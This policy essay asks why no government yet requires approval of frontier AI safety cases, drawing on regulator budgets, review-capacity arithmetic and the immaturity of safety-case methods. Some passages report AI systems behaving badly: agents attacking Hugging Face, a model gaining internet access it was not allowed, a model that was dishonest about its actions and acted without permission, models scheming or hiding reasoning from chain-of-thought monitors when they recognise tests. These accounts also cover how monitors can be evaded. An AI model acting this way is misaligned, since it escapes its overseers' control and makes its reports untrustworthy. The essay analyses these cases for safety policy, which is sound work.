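Rivalry with China is a more plausible explanation for those years, since opponents of S.B. 1047 were already citing it in 2024. But when Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly to its scope. Legislators heard the argument about China alongside several others, and there is little sign that it decided the outcome.

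A defender of the explanation can reply that the turn in Washington stopped a move toward regulator approval that had just begun. Biden's order had put in place something like the first step of Belfield's 2024 proposal, which began with notification and ended with approval. The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study how AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating the training and release of such models, including required safety evaluations. The Action Plan's use of the word "foreshadowed" suggests that the new administration also saw the order as a step toward further regulation.

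The reply is plausible, but it shows only that approval became less likely. The order lasted less than 15 months, and the later steps would have needed Congress, which did not pass an AI law while the order was in force. Revoking the order removed a source of information that a future regulator would have wanted, but it is much less clear that this prevented such a regulator from being created.

The administration's policy of dominance did not fully rule out approval within the White House. In 2026 officials considered allowing only models "proven safe" to be released, an idea that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared to the review of new drugs. CPO Magazine reports that the draft order with the 90-day review had more compulsory elements than the one Trump later signed, and that the White House abandoned it in mid-May as technology executives called to lobby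 against it. If that account is right, belief in a race with China had not settled the question before the companies lobbied.

### Pressure on allies

Washington could also have kept other countries from considering approval requirements. In Paris, Vance said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". Adamson and Madhani (2025), for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. A year later, at a summit in India, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance" of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

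An approval requirement in Europe or Britain would apply largely to American models, so any government that adopted one could expect a quarrel with Washington. That gives a close ally such as Britain a good reason to hesitate, but it doesn't show that any government did. The case would be much stronger if a government had drafted an approval clause and dropped it after an American warning, but no such clause has come to light.

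Allies have also kept asking for controls. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the world urgently needed guardrails for AI. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press (2026). This could be a sign that American pressure failed, but a government might also do this if it wanted limits on AI and didn't want to be the only one imposing them on American companies.

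### Talks between the United States and China

If the race with China is the obstacle, an agreement between the two countries might remove it. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Neither announcement mentioned limits on training or release.

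If the United States and China both held every new model back for 30 days, Kestrel and its Chinese competitor would each come out a month late, and the American lead would still be four months. The two countries would not need identical laws. China could add tests of dangerous capabilities to its existing registration procedure, and the United States could create a review of similar length.

Each side would still want to know that the other was keeping its word. Public releases are fairly easy to check, because anyone can see when a model goes on sale or its weights appear online. It would be harder to tell whether officials had examined the model properly or just let 30 days go by. Training and internal use are harder still to observe from abroad, so a joint rule requiring approval before training would need inspections of data centres or something equally intrusive. A rule limited to releases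 would avoid most of that problem, but it would leave both armies free to use whatever their countries' developers had built. Developers in other countries could also ignore it unless their governments joined.

The dialogue between the US and China could help each government judge whether the other's reviews are serious, if it leads them to use similar tests. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a November summit in Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. But it also reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A joint delay would in principle preserve that leadership, but he would have to trust China to wait.

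The summit's results were modest. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails without explaining what they were. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described a narrower agreement that a human must be involved in any major military operation. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit ended, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

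## The view that regulators lack the staff and access to judge a safety case

A law that delays a model's release for 30 days achieves little unless officials can use that time to judge the developer's safety case. Some people doubt that they could, and think legislators never required regulators to approve safety cases because no public body was able to do it. The government testing centres are small, developers hold most of the information, and new models appear every few weeks.

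### What a reviewer would need

Kestrel's developer says the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon because it did badly in a week of questions. To check that claim, reviewers first need access to the model, including versions that customers won't see. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it reveals little about what the model knows. Reviewers would want a version without those safeguards, permission to fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) and a way to connect it to tools such as laboratory software.

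Regulators also need the training records. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low score on virology is easier to believe. If it ran 40 versions of the test and reported only the lowest score, regulators can find this out only from the logs. A bill that two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to share much of this information. According to MeriTalk, they would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, access to their models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

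To repeat the developer's tests, reviewers need computing power and test questions that the developer has not seen. Some tests of weapons knowledge depend on classified information, so some staff need security clearance.

People who can challenge the argument in a safety case are the hardest thing for a regulator to find. Many engineers could confirm that Kestrel scored 12 per cent on a test, but far fewer could judge whether that score supports the claim that Kestrel is incapable of serious harm. Most of those few could get a job at Kestrel's developer.

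An approval requirement saves the regulator some work, because it can send a weak case back without running the missing tests itself. But a well-written case could easily mislead officials who only read documents, so they would still need to check some of the results themselves.

### The existing bodies

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from 8 November 2026, puts the budget of CAISI, the American testing centre, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Budget documents support both figures. The explanatory statement for the 2026 budget, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks congressional spending, gives the centre "up to $10,000,000". The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The spending plans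 of DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department that runs AISI, give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, eight times the American figure.

The ratio of AISI's funding to CAISI's depends on what one counts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, includes half of a two-year $10 million government loan in CAISI's budget, for a total of about $15 million, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. The gap may have widened since then. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that AISI would get an additional £120 million. If that money covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have about £100 million a year, or 13 times CAISI's regular funding.

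| Body | Yearly money | Staff | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million planned, before the extra £120 million | Over 100 technical staff in 2026 | None |
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of AISI's | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, across several units | Stop power |
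| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation | Roughly £100 million, nearly all from charges on the industry | About 700 in the mid-2020s | Licenses nuclear sites |

The figure for AISI's technical staff comes from DSIT's annual report (2026). CAISI probably has a few dozen people. The AI Office's 125 staff include people who work on research funding, robotics and other parts of the AI Act, so the number who work on the safety of frontier models is much smaller.

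CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has since run the centre as acting director, according to the Associated Press. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By then the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

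More money seems to buy better testing. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June, and Transformer says many people rate its technical staff among the best in Washington.

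### How many reviews at once

The average number of reviews open at once equals the number of models that arrive each month times the number of months each review takes. If four models arrive each month and each review takes two months, an average of eight reviews are open at once.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st and Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on the 30th. These four models, all at or near the frontier, give a realistic monthly rate at which regulators would receive models to review. A broader law might also have covered Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for a total of seven. The last column below assumes that each review occupies ten technical staff full time, which is a guess.

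| Models per month | Length of review | Reviews open at once | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One month | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | Two months | 8 | 80 |
| 7 | One month | 7 | 70 |
| 7 | Two months | 14 | 140 |

With just over 100 technical staff, AISI could manage the first three rows, though the second would leave few people for the research it does now. CAISI might not manage any of them. Britain's nuclear regulator has about 20 employees for each of its roughly 35 licensed sites. If AISI put its whole technical staff on eight open reviews, it would have about 12 people for each, which is fewer than the nuclear regulator has per site but not unreasonably few.

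The fourth row shows how quickly a modest shortage of reviewers becomes a long delay. A hundred reviewers make ten teams, and if each team takes two months per model, together they finish five models a month. If seven arrive each month, the queue grows by two a month. After a year, 24 models are waiting, and a new one has to wait almost five months for its review to start. That is longer than the estimated American lead of four months. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill avoids such a queue by permitting deployment if officials don't finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

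The releases behind these averages were unevenly spaced, with three of September's seven models appearing in the first three days of the month. But several of the seven were updates to existing models. A regulator that had already accepted the safety case for Claude Fable 5 could concentrate on what had changed in 5.1, much as safety engineers update a case throughout a plant's life. That could shorten many reviews to a week or two.

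AISI's record suggests a slower pace than any row of the table requires. DSIT says AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, or roughly one a month since testing began in late 2023. But AISI is a research body that chooses its own projects and has no legal right to demand access to a model. A regulator with a legal duty to review models would organise its staff differently, so its pace could differ from AISI's.

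### Whether capacity or the mandate comes first

Supporters of approval requirements object that this explanation reverses cause and effect, since hardly any government hires hundreds of reviewers for a job that does not yet exist. Britain passed a licensing law for nuclear sites in 1959 and set up an inspectorate to run it. AISI's flat £60 million fits this pattern, since DSIT's plans describe it as enough "to maintain current operations", which don't include approving anything.

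A legal duty to approve safety cases also brings a way to pay for the work, because the regulator can charge the companies that need its decision, as the nuclear regulator does. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Split evenly between five developers, that would be $20 million each. This would be trivial for the largest developers but heavy for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, which would pay 4 per cent of its revenue. Obernolte's bill provides only $20 million a year because, according to Transformer, a House rule kept it from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling.

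American drug regulation supports the objection only in part. The Food and Drug Administration did gain adequate capacity to review new drugs, but it took 30 years after Congress made its approval mandatory. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the agency had not objected by a deadline. Congress then required explicit approval, and reviews became notoriously slow. In 1992, a second law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and waiting times then fell.

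People who think capacity has to come first can reply that a frontier AI regulator would not have 30 years to build it. A nuclear station takes years to plan and build, which gives an inspectorate time to hire, but a frontier developer may release several models while a government is still recruiting. Pay is another problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the same hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Fees would help only if the law also let the regulator pay more than ordinary government salaries. Experts who expect to return to a developer in two years may also be reluctant to antagonise it.

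Money is also less help with the third problem, dependence on the developers' information. Singer and colleagues observe in *Trust but Verify* that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and even a government's own laboratory can come to depend on them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The credits will let the laboratory do far more work, but if it relied on them to judge the same companies' safety cases, it would depend on the companies it was assessing. A legal right of access would solve part of this problem, which is another reason to think that some capacity can only come after a law.

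A shortage of experts is a fairly weak explanation for why no jurisdiction has required approval. If it were the main obstacle, Britain should be closest to such a requirement, because AISI is the best-equipped of the testing bodies, but it isn't. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain founded the institute in 2023 but refrained from regulating frontier development, and the paper was still proposing a regulator for it two years later. In the June 2024 text of S.B. 1047, California's legislators dealt with the shortage by postponing compulsory audits until 2028 and assigning them to private firms. A shortage of public reviewers can push a legislature toward later deadlines or weaker checks, but it doesn't force legislators to leave release decisions entirely to the developer.

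Industry has also asked for stronger public testing bodies. The trade association techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the government announced it, and the Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies evidently don't mind capable public testers, at least while the testers cannot stop a release.

### Private evaluators as a substitute

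A government that can't hire enough experts could license private organisations to do the reviewing. These organisations can pay market salaries and may be able to expand faster than a ministry. The draft federal bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to Transformer. A frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

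Private firms would recruit from the same small group of people, so in the first few years they would mostly move existing experts between employers. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearance problem looks easier to fix than the shortage, since governments already clear employees of private defence contractors. Singer and colleagues also say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, even for a law that leaves outside evaluation optional.

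A more lasting difficulty is that the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator. An evaluator that rejects Kestrel's case may lose the contract for the next model to a more accommodating firm. The Federal Aviation Administration went further and let Boeing's own employees do part of its certification work, a practice that congressional investigators criticised after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. A law could weaken the evaluator's incentive to approve by having developers pay into a common fund and letting the regulator assign the evaluator. The regulator could also repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests and withdraw the licence of any evaluator that had missed something serious.

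All of this needs competent officials, but fewer of them. Suppose private evaluators ran Kestrel's tests and wrote a critical report on the safety case, and three officials then read the case and the report and decided whether to approve it. Fourteen open reviews would occupy 42 officials instead of 140, which is well within AISI's present size. The public authority would still judge the case, so the arrangement could meet all three conditions of the test for an approval requirement, unlike the private auditor's certificate in the June 2024 text of S.B. 1047.

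## The view that safety case methods cannot yet support a decision

Three officials with full access to Kestrel and a good report from private evaluators might still not know whether to approve it, because there is no accepted method for concluding from test results that a frontier model is safe enough. An approval requirement could therefore look premature, since officials would have to either refuse nearly every model or approve models on weak evidence.

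A developer can argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not cause it even if it could. Buhl and colleagues add a fourth option, which is to rely on other AI systems' assessments that the model is safe, but then someone has to show that those systems are trustworthy.

### Whether the model is capable of harm

Kestrel's developer makes an inability argument, based on test scores and experts' red lines. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable arguments of this kind, but expected the approach to fail eventually because models would cross the danger thresholds.

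Inability arguments may already have failed in cybersecurity. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An inability argument has to rule that level out, so the possibility that Astra reached it is enough to defeat the argument.

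Developers are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks. If a safety case claimed that a model could not carry out an 80-hour cyberattack, these tasks could not establish whether the claim was true.

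A 50 per cent success rate is also the wrong standard for many dangers. An attacker who can try 20 times, with a 5 per cent chance each time, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Longer tests are possible but expensive. Timing three skilled people on each of fifty 80-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. The next model might then complete most of the tasks.

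InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested basing capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models can't reach a top score on this measure by answering every question correctly, as they can on some tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Even if the scores were perfectly comparable, a regulator could learn from them only that Kestrel had improved, not whether it could now help someone make a virus.

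### Whether safeguards would prevent it

A developer that cannot show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities has to rely on safeguards. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, restricting who can use it, and running it in a "sandbox", an environment cut off from other systems. Evidence that the safeguards work would come from skilled people trying to defeat them and from measurements of how often the monitors miss something. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting an argument based on safeguards.

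OpenAI's recent monitoring system illustrates what a reviewer would have to judge. The company built much of it after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. As Help Net Security describes it, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the activity could continue for an hour. The developer would have to argue that an hour is too short for serious harm, which is more plausible for designing a virus than for breaking into a computer network. It would also need to know how often the software misses harmful activity entirely.

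Safeguards can also look adequate until someone examines them more closely. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Training resumed on 1 October with new safeguards, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A regulator that had approved the safeguards on 1 October might well have missed these vulnerabilities too.

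Many monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. But models often leave out things that influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

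Those models are now old, but the problem may be getting worse. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, InfoCom reports. Training can add to the difficulty, because a model that is penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down while still cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning during training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

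### Whether the model would choose to do it

The remaining argument is that Kestrel would not cause serious harm even if it had the chance. The best evidence would be an understanding of how the model makes decisions, but Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that even developers lacked this understanding. Developers instead observe the model's behavior in tests, which is much less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested.

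Feakins and colleagues mention an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reduced "scheming" from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained models to reason about written rules against deception, then tested them in more than 180 settings for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and a safety case that used 0.4 per cent as the rate in real use would probably be too optimistic.

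OpenAI's guidelines now ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels of recognition that block further training. That is sensible, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If developers look for recognition in the model's written reasoning, they again depend on the model to write down what influenced it.

Real use can reveal problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The new tests should help with similar failures in the next model, but Kestrel might fail in some other way.

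Behavioural tests are better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without asking permission. Even if the model had passed every test, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether the tests were realistic enough.

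The weakness of this argument matters most at release. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relies heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. These measures restrict a model less as access to it broadens, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. A regulator deciding on public release would therefore have to rely more on this argument, which has the least reliable evidence.

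### Three million trials

Suppose testers attack Kestrel's safeguards *n* times and never succeed. If each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To show with this confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in a million attempts, testers need about three million attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they need about 4.7 million attempts.

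| Attacks without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes expected in 100,000 real attempts, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability case with a target of less than a one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. If 1,000 people a year try to get dangerous help from Kestrel, and one in 100 of those who get it goes on to cause such an event, meeting that target requires each attempt to have less than a one in 100 million chance of getting past the safeguards. To show this, testers would need to run 300 million attacks without a success.

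A developer can reduce that number by combining safeguards that fail independently. If the model fails to refuse at most one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses at most one in 1,000, both fail on at most one request in a million. The developer could support each safeguard's figure with about 3,000 trials, although the combined claim is a little less certain because either bound could be wrong. But the safeguards may not fail independently, since an unusually worded request that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the requests that get past the model, the combined failure rate could be as high as one in 2,000.

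Automated testing makes three million prompts affordable, but making them independent samples of real use is much harder. Testers often write a few kinds of attack and reword them. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 ideas with 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate for such ideas is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

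Real attackers don't pick prompts at random either. They change their approach when it fails and share what works, so a weakness that 3,000 test prompts miss might appear in thousands of conversations the following week. Ordinary use is also hard to sample, because nobody knows what millions of people will ask Kestrel to do next year or what software they will connect to it. If Kestrel detects that it is being tested, its behaviour in the tests may not represent its normal behaviour at all. The formula therefore gives the minimum amount of testing needed under ideal conditions.

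Engineers in older industries can't test for such rare events directly either. They calculate the chance of a nuclear accident from well-understood physics and the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they have measured for decades. Frontier AI has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification, can cope with general-purpose neural networks.

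### How much risk is acceptable

To decide whether to approve Kestrel, officials would need both a reliable estimate of its risk and a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in other industries often prohibit the highest risks, accept the lowest, and require operators to reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. They can also set a comparative standard, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver, but no existing safe product is an obvious comparison for a frontier model.

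Developers have not set precise limits on the risk they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. None of the companies stated a limit that combined probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability. xAI's threshold for harm from misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as stopping 99 per cent of attacks.

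These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents suggest. But a regulator could not use the documents to decide how safe Kestrel has to be. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let the companies take account of the risks their competitors run. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without good safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. If a regulator adopted this reasoning, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone.

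Better science won't settle how many deaths a society should risk for the benefits of a model, but a legislature could set the level or tell a regulator to do it. The legislature wouldn't have to choose a number. British safety law, for example, often requires operators to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle could help with AI, because simply multiplying probability by severity makes even a tiny chance of human extinction seem to outweigh everything else. Regulators would still need some idea of what good precautions look like, and the lack of standards is the biggest problem here.

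### Standards that don't yet exist

Supporters of AI safety cases often justify them by pointing to the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that these supporters rely on the reputation of older industries without adopting enough of their methods. If an AI safety case consists of tests on a finished model, the comparison gives little reason to trust it. At worst it is "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

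Safety engineers usually start by listing hazards, but AI researchers disagree about what counts as one. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal. This could count as a hazard in every case, or only if it might cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and a regulator would need to know who decides. Carmakers can derive detailed safety requirements from an international standard, ISO 26262, but frontier developers have no similar standard. Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

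Feakins and colleagues still think developers can write useful safety cases. They sketch one that covers deceptive models and models that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

Buhl and colleagues reached a similar view in 2024. They found no agreed methodology or standard for an adequate safety case, and no reliable safeguards for future models with much more dangerous capabilities. They warned that without these, safety cases could be unreliable and biased, and people might trust them too much. They also suggested that regulators might want to wait until they could tell developers clearly what to expect. This is good support for delaying an approval requirement, especially because Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases.

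But they concluded from the lack of safeguards that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently advanced model if nobody can yet write an adequate case for it. They did not ask governments to wait for proof that safety cases work. They noted that there is little empirical evidence of this even in older industries, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

### Who has to prove what

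If approval is required, a regulator that can't tell whether Kestrel is safe can refuse to approve it. Poor methods are then first of all the developer's problem, and the developer has a strong financial reason to improve them. Without the requirement, the developer can sell Kestrel despite the same lack of evidence.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. The guidelines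 do not cover deployment.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It had already acted on similar reasoning in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment.

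So at least one leading developer thinks it can use these immature methods to make decisions, and that a lack of evidence can be a reason to stop. Its proposal does not say who would impose the requirement on other companies. In early December, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross set capability limits, but it also left the role of governments open, according to InfoCom.

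Someone who favors delay can reply that a company's decision is easier than a regulator's. OpenAI's chief scientist can veto a run because the evidence seems weak, and change his mind a week later. A regulator has to treat companies alike and may have to defend its refusal in court, which is difficult without a published standard.

There is also a risk that no honest safety case for a frontier model could pass. An approval requirement would then be a ban, and legislators who want a ban should vote for one openly. If they don't want one, the regulator will come under pressure to accept weak cases, and the public may trust an approved model more than it should.

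The regulator could avoid some of these problems by approving a model for limited use. It could allow Kestrel only for a small group of vetted customers while its developer gathered more evidence. If this reduced dangerous attempts from 1,000 a year to ten, the developer in the earlier calculation would need three million clean trials instead of 300 million. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that safety cases for more capable models may have to cover narrower uses.

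Legislators have given regulators the power to refuse approval before safety assessment methods were mature. Britain passed its licensing law for nuclear sites in 1959, six years before the industry formally introduced safety cases. The June 2024 text of S.B. 1047 likewise required "reasonable assurance" about models that nobody knew how to assess well. The immaturity of the methods better explains why many experts recommended starting with voluntary safety cases than why no legislature has gone further.

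Better standards may be on the way. OpenAI says international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Regulators could apply its standards, although the companies would have helped decide what counts as good evidence about their own models. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, has called for measures beyond rules, including a new science of controlling AI agents and safety systems with as much redundancy as those of nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

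Better methods would narrow the range of plausible risk estimates, but while the range is wide, people could still disagree about what to do. Suppose two officials agree that Kestrel's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between one in a thousand and one in a billion. One may want to keep it off the market until its developer rules out the higher figure, while the other may want to allow it until someone rules out the lower one. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof, even though they agree about the methods. People who want to delay an approval requirement because the methods are immature could show that this is their real concern by saying what evidence would be enough.

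## The view that approval before release is the wrong instrument for general-purpose software

Companies can release most software, such as a web browser, without first proving anything to a regulator, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. Some opponents of approval requirements think frontier models should be treated the same way. They argue that approval works for products with a known use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have, so they don't see the lack of a requirement as an oversight by legislatures.

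### Precedents for reviewing software

Regulators review software in advance when it is part of a product with a fixed purpose. American aviation officials check flight-control software as part of the aircraft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certifies medical devices and software through a modified version of its process for drugs, as Salvador notes in *Certified Safe* (2024). Legal classification usually depends on the use the maker intends, so a spreadsheet doesn't become a medical device just because a hospital keeps its records in it.

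Governments have rarely required permission to release general-purpose software. In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to export encryption software, which can scramble any kind of message, because the government listed it with munitions. China requires providers to register generative AI services, including general-purpose chatbots, before opening them to the public.

The American and Chinese governments have both made people wait for permission to distribute software, so prior approval is less foreign to software than its opponents suggest. But neither government's rules are a precedent for approving a safety case. American officials controlled who abroad could get encryption, not whether it was safe to use, and Chinese officials mostly look at content.

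### What a fixed use gives the reviewer

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The program can fail in two main ways, by missing the disease or by sending healthy people to a specialist. Reviewers can run it on 1,000 photographs that doctors have already graded and count both kinds of error. Clinics then receive the same program the reviewers tested, and trained staff can read on its label which patients it suits.

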